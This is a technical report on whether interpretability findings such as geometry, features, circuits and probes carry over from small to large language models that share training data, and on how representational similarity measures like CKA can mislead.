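# Training Data and the Transfer of Internal Structure from Small to Large Language Models

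## What it means for a finding to carry over, and what provenance covers

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers set its internal numbers, called parameters, by training it on a very large body of text, called a corpus. They design the training procedure but not the computation the model learns, which interpretability researchers try to work out. Much of their research uses small models, with a few million to a few billion parameters, in the hope that the results also hold in the far larger models that companies deploy. The results seem more likely to hold when the small and large models learned from the same text. Whether they are depends on what it means for a result to hold and on what counts as the same text.

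Researchers work on small models partly because they require less computing power. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the finest-grained methods for explaining model behaviour by internal computation can need more computing power than is practical for the largest models. Fitting one such tool to a model of nine billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours. Access to the leading models is also limited. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), most users receive text and, at best, the log-probabilities of a handful of likely tokens, so academic groups study small open models instead and rarely measure directly whether the insights transfer. A small model also takes little enough computing power to train again with one thing changed, which any experiment on training data requires.

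### What researchers look for inside a model

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer computes two updates and adds them to this vector. The attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a step called an MLP transforms what is already at that position. The vector at any layer is therefore the token's initial encoding plus the sum of all updates so far. A **representation** is the value of such a vector for a given input at a given layer. Its length varies from model to model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a family of models for research of this kind, with vectors ranging from 512 numbers in the smallest of the eight original models to 5,120 in the largest.

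A **direction** is a line through the space of these vectors along which a concept can be read or changed. If φ is a vector of length one along that line and h is the model's current representation, the product φ · h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Researchers have found a direction for refusal, meaning declining a request. Barez and colleagues consider this linear picture a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only or complete way the model represents it.

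A **feature** is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Barez and colleagues require that activity along the feature both predict the concept and causally affect behaviour connected with it. Single neurons seldom meet this standard, since many respond to several unrelated things.

A **circuit** is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. One attention head (a unit within an attention step) has recorded at each position which token came just before. A second head uses that record to find what followed "Ada" the last time and makes "Lovelace" more likely.

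### Four senses of carrying over

The weakest thing that can carry over is *geometry*. Two models share geometry when they arrange the same inputs alike, so that sentences close together in one are close together in the other. Models can share geometry to different degrees. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models on ordinary web text and found a correlation of about 0.53 between their overall layouts, but only about 0.10 when counting just each sentence's nearest neighbours. The layouts were more alike in how they arranged broad topics than in which sentences they placed closest together.

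*Features* carry over when the larger model represents the same properties as the smaller one. Shared geometry does not guarantee this, because a property that appears in one sentence in ten thousand hardly affects an average over all sentences. That rare property may be exactly the one a safety researcher cares about.

For *circuits*, it is hard to define what counts as "the same." Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which two circuits might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they form, how they connect to other components, and which region of the weights or activations they occupy. In practice, circuits can match in some of these respects and differ in others. Trott looked at heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, across nine random seeds at each of four Pythia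 sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about two billion tokens of training, but the layer they appeared in varied considerably. (Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to predictions, so even here sameness of function is an assumption.) Separately trained models can also arrive at the same algorithm through different representations, which Barez and colleagues call weak universality. They call it strong universality when the representations also converge, and they find more support for the weak form.

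Last, a *tool* may carry over. For example, a probe that reads a property from a model's activations, or a direction that steers its behaviour, may be built in the small model and still work in the large one after some translation. This kind of transfer has the most practical value, and the other kinds do not guarantee it. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested similarity and tool transfer separately in models that had each learned a single language. They first found that an English and a German model arranged translated sentences alike. They then fitted a rotation from the English model to the German one, inserted a rotated English state into the German model while it was completing a factual sentence, and checked whether the answer changed. In most cases it changed to the English model's answer. They ran this test because a high similarity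 score alone does not show that the receiving model can use the inserted state. A working tool does not prove that the circuits match either, since two networks can produce the same output by different internal routes.

### What provenance covers

Trott describes a trained model by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset. Provenance concerns the dataset, but the phrase "the same dataset" is imprecise.

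Shared provenance can mean that two models trained on the same documents. Their training data can also overlap to widely varying degrees, because corpora with different names often draw on one source. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose training data, uses 25 corpora, including C4 and Falcon RefinedWeb. Both are filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a model trained on one has probably been trained on some of the other.

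The mixture can vary while the sources stay the same. Several of the DataDecide corpora are versions of Dolma 1.7 with the code, mathematics or Reddit posts removed, and three more blend Dolma with another corpus in proportions of 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

Models of different sizes cannot match in training text, tokens per parameter and amount of repetition all at once, so two such models said to have had "the same data" still differ in at least one of these. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens, which is some 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Magnusson and colleagues instead fixed the ratio at 100 tokens per parameter, which gives their smallest model about 400 million tokens and their largest 100 billion. Matching both the text and the ratio would require training the larger model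 on the same text more times than the smaller one.

Finally, another model may have written some of the training documents, or chosen or cleaned them, as with the FineWeb-Pro corpus in the DataDecide collection. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the other model's outputs. Two models can therefore share an origin even if they have no human-written documents in common.

### Why released families cannot settle the question

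One could look for an answer in published models. Developers commonly release a family of models, several sizes under one name, and one could check whether small models resemble larger models from the same family more than they resemble models from other families. If they do, the reason might be their training data, since models in a family usually share much of it. But it might also be their shared tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) or architecture, or the fact that the developer made the small model from the large one, as sometimes happens.

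König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat this as confounding, a common problem in observational studies in medicine and economics. In their example, newer model families reach a given benchmark score with less computation. Better architecture could explain this, but so could training data, which came to resemble the benchmark tasks over the same years. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded variables, and developers often don't disclose their data mixture. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) takes the observational approach, regressing the similarity between 30 released models, compared in 435 pairs, on ten of their properties. Similarity was higher where both models in a pair had trained on a lot of data. That is a useful lead, but the models with more data may well differ from the rest in ways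 outside the ten properties.

Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Every size received the same data in the same order, so a different corpus cannot explain internal differences between two Pythia models. They also published 154 snapshots of each model and the tools to reconstruct every batch of training text. The remaining explanation is size, which involves several changes at once. The number of layers rises from 6 to 36, although the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 and the 410-million one has 24. The learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00012, and the number of training tokens per parameter also falls.

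Pythia includes a second set of models, trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The suite therefore varies both model size and training corpus, but the two corpora differ only in how much material is repeated. Comparing the two sets of models provides information about duplication and very little else.

### The claims, and a comparison that would test them

The strong claim is that a finding carries over between models when, and only when, they share their training data, and that other differences matter little. The best-known earlier version of this claim is a blog post by an OpenAI employee, jbetker (2023), titled *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. jbetker had noticed that image generators of quite different design produced the same images when trained long enough on the same dataset, and concluded that model behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else".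 This observation is about outputs and does not cover internal structure.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that the internal structure of trained networks mainly reflects the structure of data. If the relevant structure in the data is common to all large bodies of text, models trained on different corpora should develop similar internal structure, and provenance would hardly matter. The results of Zhou and colleagues give some support to this. Across 36 pairs of languages, their separately trained models scored 0.78 out of 1 for similarity on translated sentences, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were mismatched. Besides evidence that data shapes models, the strong claim about provenance therefore needs evidence that findings about internal structure hold when model size changes but fail when the corpus changes.

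The weak claim is that shared provenance contributes something, alongside other possible causes such as size itself, architecture (including the tokenizer), lineage and the method of comparison. Size is a serious candidate even when the training data is fixed. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) found that layers in the larger Pythia models settle close to their final state within the first fifth of training, while layers in the smaller ones keep changing for much longer. The method of comparison matters because, as Wu and Khosla's figures show, the same models can look similar or dissimilar depending on which distances are included in the score.

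An experiment to separate these accounts needs at least four models, a small and a large one for each of two training corpora, A and B. All four use the same tokenizer and the same architecture, scaled up or down, and each starts from its own random weights so that none is derived from another. The experimenter compares them on text from neither corpus, and also trains each model a second time with a new random seed. The similarity between the two runs of a model is the seed ceiling, the highest similarity that any other pair can reasonably reach.

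In a hypothetical case, the seed ceiling is 0.80, small A scores 0.70 against large A, and small B scores 0.45 against large A. Changing the size then lowers the score by 0.10, and changing the data lowers it by a further 0.25. Provenance matters more than size here, but size is not negligible, so the strong claim would need softening. Scores of 0.79 and 0.45 would vindicate that claim. Scores of 0.50 and 0.49 would mean that size accounts for nearly all of the drop and that a shared corpus makes almost no difference.

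The remaining pairs guard against misreadings. If small B also scored 0.45 against large B, which was trained on the same corpus, the likely cause would be that corpus B produces an unusual small model, and the mismatch with corpus A would explain little. Comparing small A with small B measures the effect of changing the data without changing the size, which shows whether the effects of data and size simply add up. These comparisons give an answer only for geometry, and features, circuits and tools each need to be measured separately on the same models.

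Nobody appears to have published this comparison for internal structure, although the models for a modest version of it already exist. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained and released 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They studied benchmark accuracy and found that the ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two corpora at 1 billion about 80 per cent of the time. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses part of the same grid to study prediction error over the course of training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) varies all three factors in its title, but it too studies behaviour. *PolyPythias* (2025) can be used to estimate seed ceilings, because it extends Pythia to ten seeds at each of five sizes, though on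 only one corpus. In DataDecide, the second and third seeds below 1 billion parameters stop a quarter of the way through training, so those runs would have to be finished before they could provide a ceiling for fully trained small models.

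## How models of different sizes are compared, and how the scores mislead

The four-model experiment needs a score for how similar two models are, and the choice of score can determine the result. Models of different widths can't be compared by subtracting their vectors, since one vector might have 512 numbers and the other 5,120. Even when the widths are equal, the fifth number in one model's vector has no particular connection to the fifth number in the other's. The usual measures avoid these problems, but most of them also depend directly on width and depth. A large model can therefore score as more or less similar to other models for reasons unrelated to what it learned from its corpus.

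### The measures

All the measures start from two tables of vectors. To build them, a researcher runs the same N texts through both models, picks a layer in each, and keeps one vector per text from that layer. The vector is commonly the average over the text's tokens, so the two tokenizers can split the text differently. The small model's vectors form the rows of a table X, with as many columns as the model is wide. The large model's vectors form a table Y, with the same N rows and more columns.

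Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for neural networks, replaces each table with a table of similarities between texts. The researcher first subtracts each column's average, then computes K = XXᵀ, whose entry for texts i and j is the product of their two vectors, and L = YYᵀ in the same way. These tables, called kernels, have N rows and N columns however wide the models are. The score is

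CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A score of 1 means that one kernel is a multiple of the other. CKA ignores any rotation of either model's space and any uniform change of scale.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, lists the dissimilarity of every pair of texts in each model and correlates the two lists. Wu and Khosla define dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two vectors, and they compare the lists by rank. Stretching the distances without changing their order therefore doesn't affect the RSA score, though it would change CKA.

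Mutual nearest neighbours is a simpler measure. For each text, the researcher finds the k texts closest to it in each model, calculates the fraction that appear in both sets, and averages this fraction over all N texts. The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are or on anything outside the two sets. Whole topics could move further apart in one model without changing the score.

Other measures fit a translation from one model to the other. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖Y − XR‖, after scaling both tables to the same overall size and padding the narrower one with zeros. Ridge regression allows any matrix W, so it can correct for stretching and shearing as well as rotation. It minimises ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖², where the penalty λ keeps the entries of W small. The result also depends on the direction of the fit. A linear map from 512 numbers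 to 5,120 can reach at most 512 independent directions in the larger model, while a map from the larger model can cover every direction in the smaller one. If the source table has more columns than there are texts, regression can fit even noise almost perfectly, so the score must be computed on texts that weren't used in the fitting.

In model stitching, the researcher feeds the output of one model's early layers through a fitted map into the later layers of the other and checks how well the combined network performs. This test ignores any difference that the receiving layers do not use. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) accordingly treats stitching as a measure of compatibility and not of similarity. (The same kind of map can also carry a probe from one model to another, which tests a tool.)

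### How CKA can hide a disagreement

Suppose two models have the centred kernels K = 100uuᵀ + vvᵀ and L = 100uuᵀ + wwᵀ, where u, v and w are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per text. Both models spread the texts widely along u, which might separate news from fiction. Each also spreads them slightly along a second direction, v in the first model and w in the second. Only the shared direction contributes to ⟨K, L⟩, which equals 100 × 100 = 10,000. The squared length of each kernel is 100² + 1² = 10,001. CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, although the models share only one of their two directions.

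This happens because CKA in effect weights each direction by the square of its variance. Regression weights each direction by its variance, so using one of these models to predict the other would explain 100/101 of the variance, about 99 per cent. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) pairs the best-matching directions and can average their correlations equally, which gives 0.5. Equal weighting also counts directions that hold only noise, so the lower score is not necessarily better. But if the feature a researcher cares about lies along v, the other model may lack it despite a CKA of 0.9999.

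Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed the effect in BERT, an early language model. They took the vectors from its last layer and deleted directions of variation one by one, starting with the smallest. For each similarity measure, they recorded how many directions they had to delete before the vectors differed from the originals more than two BERT models trained from different random seeds differ from each other. CKA reached that point only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading sentiment from the vectors had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Procrustes reached it at about 85 per cent and a weighted form of CCA at about 55. However, CCA was too sensitive to the seed. It rated layer 7 of two differently seeded models as further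 apart than layer 7 and any other layer within one model. This sensitivity would make the effect of a corpus hard to detect.

### The claim that larger models converge

Much of the interest in size and similarity comes from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between models of images and models of text, because they all approach a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. If so, the source of the training data should matter less as models grow, since different corpora would describe the same world. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and measured how many neighbours the two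 models shared, taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. Researchers also reported rising similarity under global measures such as CKA.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which size alone can produce such a rise. One is width. With a limited number of texts, even unrelated vectors have a CKA above zero, because small accidental correlations add up over many dimensions. This chance level is roughly proportional to width divided by the number of texts. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over random pairings of the texts as √(P₁P₂)/(N − 1), where N is the number of texts and P is each model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that share its variance. In the worked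 example P is only 1.02, because one direction holds nearly all the variance. If activations were instead spread evenly over all dimensions, then with 1,024 texts two unrelated models of Pythia's smallest width would have a CKA of about 0.33, and two of its largest width about 0.83. Real activations are far less even, so real chance levels are lower, but they can still differ between sizes. Mutual nearest neighbours has a chance level of k/(N − 1) at any width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 texts.

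The other source of inflation is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best match. There are 36 pairs of layers between two 6-layer models and 1,296 between two 36-layer models, and the highest of 1,296 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 36.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffled the items for one model, so that each caption's vector was paired with the vector for the wrong image, and recomputed the score. They did this 200 times to estimate the range of scores that occur when there is no relation. They took a threshold τ that about 5 per cent of these scores exceed and rescaled the observed score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s fell below τ. With a threshold of 0.50, for instance, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20. When the reported score was the best over all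 layers, they searched for the best layers again in every shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs, each a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The corrected global scores showed no systematic increase with model size. A version of CKA restricted to short distances also showed no agreement after correction, so the models increasingly had the same items as neighbours but did not place them at similar distances. The researchers call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. None of their pairs matched a small language model with a large one, so the study is relevant to cross-size comparison mainly for its method.

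Shi and colleagues dispute the part about global similarity, arguing that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold for a best-of-all-layers score is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the best observed score. If that chance level rises faster with model size than the score does, the corrected score falls even when the match has not become worse. In their tests, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family but only lowered it from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. On this evidence, global convergence is an open question.

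The neighbour result is more robust, but it also depends on choices that papers rarely discuss. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping and only scaled each vector to length one, the trends at mid depth along the BLOOMZ family reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbours. Scores also depend on the number of test items. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. A larger set has more near-duplicates of each item, so agreeing on the ten nearest requires finer distinctions. But relative to chance, the overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about fourteen times. Scores stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set, at least when that number was not very small.

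Debiased CKA avoids the width problem without shuffling. It replaces the sums in the CKA formula with estimates that leave out each text's similarity to itself, the source of much of the inflation. When texts are paired at random, its average is exactly zero at any width, and with 1,024 texts it typically varies by only about 0.001 by chance. In Shi and colleagues' four families, the permutation correction changed the debiased trend by at most 0.06. But searching over many layers still raises the best score by chance, and debiasing does not correct for this, so a comparison that reports the best match still needs a permutation test of the whole search.

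### Identical features, different scores

Chance inflation makes models look more alike than they are, but width can also hide a real match between small models. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It can give each feature a direction and let the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If only a few features are active at a time, they can still be recovered from the shorter vector.

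In their model, a vector y equals Az, where z lists the strengths of F features and the matrix A packs them into d dimensions. They prove that with many test inputs, both CKA and RSA depend only on AᵀA, the table of overlaps between feature directions. Two networks with the same features will therefore score below 1 if they pack those features differently. For independent random packings, the expected score is about d/(d + F), or roughly d/F when there are far more features than dimensions.

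Suppose every Pythia model stored the same 10,000 features and packed them at random. Two of the smallest models, 512 numbers wide, would have a CKA of about 0.05. Two of the largest, 5,120 wide, would score 0.34, and a small one compared with a large one would score 0.13. All the models store identical features, but a reader might conclude from these scores that larger models converge. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found that pairs sharing only some of their features could score higher than pairs sharing all of them, because the pairs that shared all their features packed them more tightly. The calculation assumes that the packings are independent and the features uncorrelated. Networks with similar architecture and data may well pack their features in similar ways, so the example shows the direction of the bias but not its likely size.

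This is one possible explanation for the early finding in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that CKA between image networks approaches 1 as they become wider. Theories of very wide networks predict a real convergence, so we can't tell from this finding alone which explanation is right. Permutation tests don't help, because the shortfall remains even with unlimited test inputs.

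One possible remedy is to extract the features first and compare those. Liu and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. When they trained the autoencoders on the true features of an artificial system, agreement returned to nearly 1 at every width where recovery is possible in principle. Autoencoders trained without the true features recovered part of the lost agreement. In trained vision and language models, the extracted features also agreed more than the raw activations did. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar gains for regression between vision networks, so the problem affects fitted maps too. Shi and colleagues expect neighbour overlap to stay high in some cases where superposition lowers CKA, but they have not tested this.

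### What the models can agree about

A score above chance shows that two models have something in common, but what they share may be trivial. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compared small transformers with two older kinds of network on five artificial tasks, such as modular arithmetic and matching brackets. CKA between architectures stayed moderate even on tasks where all the networks performed near chance, so the similarity could not have come from a shared solution. It probably came from structure in the inputs or from crude rules of thumb that all the networks learned.

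*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) also suggests that the shared structure can be coarse. The study took matched items from two modalities and replaced every correct partner with a wrong but similar one. CKA was higher afterwards than in any of 256 random re-pairings that kept 80 per cent of the correct pairs. A permutation test would not reveal this problem, because random shuffling breaks up the broad categories as well as the individual matches.

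Wu and Khosla studied this question in language models. To separate near pairs from far ones, they used the ordinary rank correlation of RSA but counted a pair of sentences only if at least one was among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model. For their 16 models and 10,000 web sentences, the score was about 0.10 when k was 50, as mentioned earlier, about 0.31 when k was 2,000, and about 0.53 over all pairs. Part of this difference may be statistical, because the distances between nearby sentences differ so little that a little noise can change their order. The result is compatible with that of Gröger and colleagues, who asked whether agreement about neighbours increases with capability, because agreement can increase and still be low.

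The similarity scores also depended on the test sentences. Similarity was 0.48 for a varied set, 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning in different words, and 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. A study that tested only grammar would therefore report less convergence for the same 16 models than one that tested only paraphrase.

Wu and Khosla then altered the sentences given to one model in each pair but not the other. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "the president advised the doctor" and its reverse, barely changed the score. The similarity on these sentences could come largely from both models encoding the same words. Changing "nobody is riding the bicycle" to "a person is riding the bicycle" had a much larger effect, and across such sentences similarity fell from 0.43 to 0.18. When Wu and Khosla gave both models shuffled lists of invented words,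 with no meaning or grammar, similarity was still 0.31. Two models can therefore have a substantial similarity score without understanding their input in the same way, or without understanding it at all.

The choice of test data also affects similarity scores in vision. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found that some pairs were much more alike on one dataset than on another. The stability of a pair's similarity depended mostly on the models' training objective, while architecture and size seemed to matter little. The influence of test data complicates a well-known result from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 develop similar representations. The networks were compared on test images from these same two datasets,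 which both come from a single larger collection, so the result is weak evidence that the source of the training data does not matter.

The choice of layer can affect a CKA score as much as the choice of text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.875 between language models before the point in the computation where they reach a decision, and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that findings about how models process input should carry over between architectures, but that findings about late-layer reasoning probably will not. The first conclusion is too strong, because a high CKA does not establish that two models use the same circuits. In the paper's own experiments, disabling single attention heads changed the output in up to 43 to 63 per cent of cases in models with one common type of attention, but in only 20 per cent with another, and CKA did not reflect this difference.

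### Controls for a comparison across sizes

The cleanest test of the effect of training data keeps the two model sizes fixed and changes only the corpus. In the four-model experiment, comparing small A with large A and small B with large A involves the same widths, the same number of layer pairs and the same texts, so most of the distortion from size is common to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Some distortion can remain because a change of corpus may alter a model's effective dimension, so each pair still needs debiased CKA or its own permutation test. The estimated effect of size is much less reliable, because a larger model differs in width, depth and the packing of its features all at once. This also weakens any claim that training data matters more or less than size, since the estimate for training data is fairly clean but the one for size is not.

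Each model size also has its own seed ceiling, so neither ceiling alone is the right standard for comparing a small model with a large one. Suppose small models trained on corpus A with different seeds score 0.60 against each other, and large ones score 0.80. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, a small and a large model that store the same features should score the geometric mean of the two ceilings, √(0.60 × 0.80), or about 0.69. A cross-size score of 0.68 would therefore not indicate that size had changed what the models represent. If the experimenter used only the large models' ceiling, the same score would look like a loss of 0.12.

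The comparison also needs a lower limit. Untrained networks with the same architectures and tokenizers show how much similarity arises before any learning, and lists of invented words show how much remains without meaning. The experimenter should also compare mismatched texts on similar topics, to check that the score depends on the individual texts and not just on their topics. If small A and large A score no higher than these controls, the measure has not detected any effect of their shared corpus.

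Differences in competence can be mistaken for effects of the training data. A small model may resemble its larger counterpart poorly because it has not yet learned what the larger one has, and a harder corpus could widen this gap. It helps to compare the models both at the end of training and at points where they predict the test text equally well. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* likewise recommends reading CKA together with task performance, probe accuracy and the similarity between seeds.

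The experimenter should choose the layers, the preprocessing and the number of nearest neighbours before looking at the scores, and use at least one global and one local measure. The test texts should include the distinctions being studied, because scores on general web text give little evidence of, for example, whether two models represent negation similarly.

Finally, these comparisons usually rest on only a few training runs. The scores of three model sizes can be ordered in six ways, so even if size had no effect, the scores would rise steadily with size one time in six. Training three seeds at each of two sizes gives nine small–large pairs, but the nine scores are not independent because they come from only six models. Adding test sentences makes each score more precise but does not make up for having few runs.

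## What happens when the training data are changed on purpose

Released models differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of their training data, so the better evidence comes from researchers who trained their own models on data they chose. Some kept the model size fixed, changed the data and compared the models' internals. Others changed the data in the same way at several sizes, which is closer to the four-model experiment, but most of this second group measured only how well the models predicted text.

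### Shared examples and shared tasks

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of classifiers, pairs of autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) and pairs of small language models. They varied the fraction of training data that the two models in a pair shared from 0 to 1, and compared the models with CKA. In a second design, they kept the images the same and changed what each network had to predict from them.

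CKA generally rose with both data overlap and task overlap. The mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for the two together.

These mutual information figures reflect how reliably CKA changes with overlap, not how much it changes. A perfectly regular rise in CKA from 0.70 to 0.71 as overlap went from 0 to 1 would give as high a figure as a rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The figures therefore don't show that a shared task adds more similarity than shared data does. The task figure also comes from a single image dataset and a single architecture, ResNet18.

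Removing all overlap between two training sets may also be a smaller change than it seems. Two halves of a collection such as C4 would share no documents, but they would have the same sources, categories and style, and nearly identical statistics. Such an experiment tests whether it matters that two models saw the same documents, but a model's provenance includes much more than the specific documents it saw.

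A later version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, adds large language models and diffusion models, which generate images. It reports that both kinds of overlap are positively associated with similarity in many settings. The evidence was clear for models that classify images and text but weaker for models that generate language, the kind this report covers, possibly because language models are trained on so much text that the particular documents matter little, provided they come from similar sources. The 2025 experiments paired small models with the same architecture, so they don't show whether shared data makes a small model resemble a much larger one.

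In language models, data and task are hard to separate. The formal task is always to predict the next token, but what that requires depends on the text. Predicting code involves tracking brackets and variable names, while predicting a novel involves tracking the people in the story. Some of the DataDecide corpora are versions of Dolma with the code removed, so training on them changes the task as well as the data.

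*Convergent World Representations and* (2026) separates tasks more cleanly, using a controlled setting where models learn about cities through different relational tasks. Models that learned different tasks developed distinct geometries, but when each model learned several tasks, the geometries aligned, even between models with no task in common. This supports one proposed explanation for the Platonic representation hypothesis, that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. If the same is true of text, two broad corpora could produce similar models without sharing documents, while two narrow ones might not. However, when models trained on all the tasks were fine-tuned to add new cities, some tasks interfered with fitting those cities into the existing geometry. Two models with similar initial training may therefore still absorb later data differently.

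Findings from classifiers may also not generalise to language models. Classifiers learn from labels that people supply, whereas language models are self-supervised, meaning they learn from the text itself. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that the pattern of similarities among self-supervised vision models was more consistent across test datasets than the pattern among classifiers or image–text models.

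### Models with no text in common

Zhou and colleagues compared models that were each trained on a different language, so the training corpora differed about as much as ordinary text can. Their main experiments used nine languages from Goldfish, a family of small monolingual models. The models had the same architecture but separate vocabularies and training texts. The amounts of text were comparable after adjusting for how much text each language needs to convey the same information. English made up at most 0.1 per cent of the other languages' corpora, too little to explain the similarity between the models.

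Goldfish includes models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text, and the average CKA between languages rose at every step. The models for 5 and 10 megabytes have 39 million parameters, and those for 100 and 1,000 megabytes have 125 million, so the increase from 10 to 100 megabytes could come from either more data or more parameters. Similarity also rose in the other two steps, which keep the architecture fixed, so model size is not needed to explain the trend.

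CKA also depended on the languages the models were trained on. With 1,000 megabytes of training data each, the English model scored 0.82 against the German one and 0.81 against the French one, while the Chinese model scored only 0.64 against the Arabic one and 0.65 against the Hindi one. Across the 36 pairs, CKA was lower when the two languages' grammars differed more (correlation −0.64) and when the models' average prediction error was higher (−0.43). After accounting for prediction error, grammatical distance explained a further 19 per cent of the variation, so the lower scores for distant languages were not only due to some models having learned their language less well.

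Zhou and colleagues compared models with the same number of parameters but different amounts of training text, 1,000 megabytes against 100 and 10 against 5. Each model was most similar to the one trained on the same language, but some of that similarity probably comes from the test. Two English models were given the same English sentence, whereas an English and a French model were given translations with different words in a different order. Wu and Khosla's altered sentences suggested that two models can score as similar largely because both encode the same words. Comparing models trained on two separate English corpora would be fairer.

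A further experiment used five models of roughly one billion parameters from different research groups: Pythia in English, Zh-Pythia in Chinese, Tucano in Portuguese, Bielik in Polish and Minerva in Italian. Their average CKA was 0.71 on translated sentences and 0.18 on mismatched ones. The English Pythia scored 0.84 with Tucano and 0.82 with Minerva, but 0.70 with Zh-Pythia, despite their common design. Closeness of language seems to have mattered more than design among these five models, although ten pairs of models that differ in many ways can't establish this.

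For geometry, these results contradict the "only when" part of the strong claim about provenance, because models with no training text in common arranged translated sentences in similar ways. The corpus may still matter, since the scores varied considerably between languages. Agreement could also be much lower on rare or specialised distinctions, which CKA mostly fails to detect.

### Why more data could make models more alike

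*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation for why the amount of data matters. Its starting point is that things have attributes, and that a model represents a thing by adding up directions for its attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is both a piece of transport infrastructure and a tourist attraction. In simplified notation, the representation of an input X is

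f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z lists which attributes X has, M gives how strongly the model expresses each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The table A contains the model's direction for each attribute, and η is error. Z depends only on the input, so it is the same for all models, but training data can affect M, A and η. Two models with different training data could therefore have the same nearest neighbours, because the same things share many attributes, but different distances between them. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that agreement between models about neighbours increased with capability, while agreement about distances did not.

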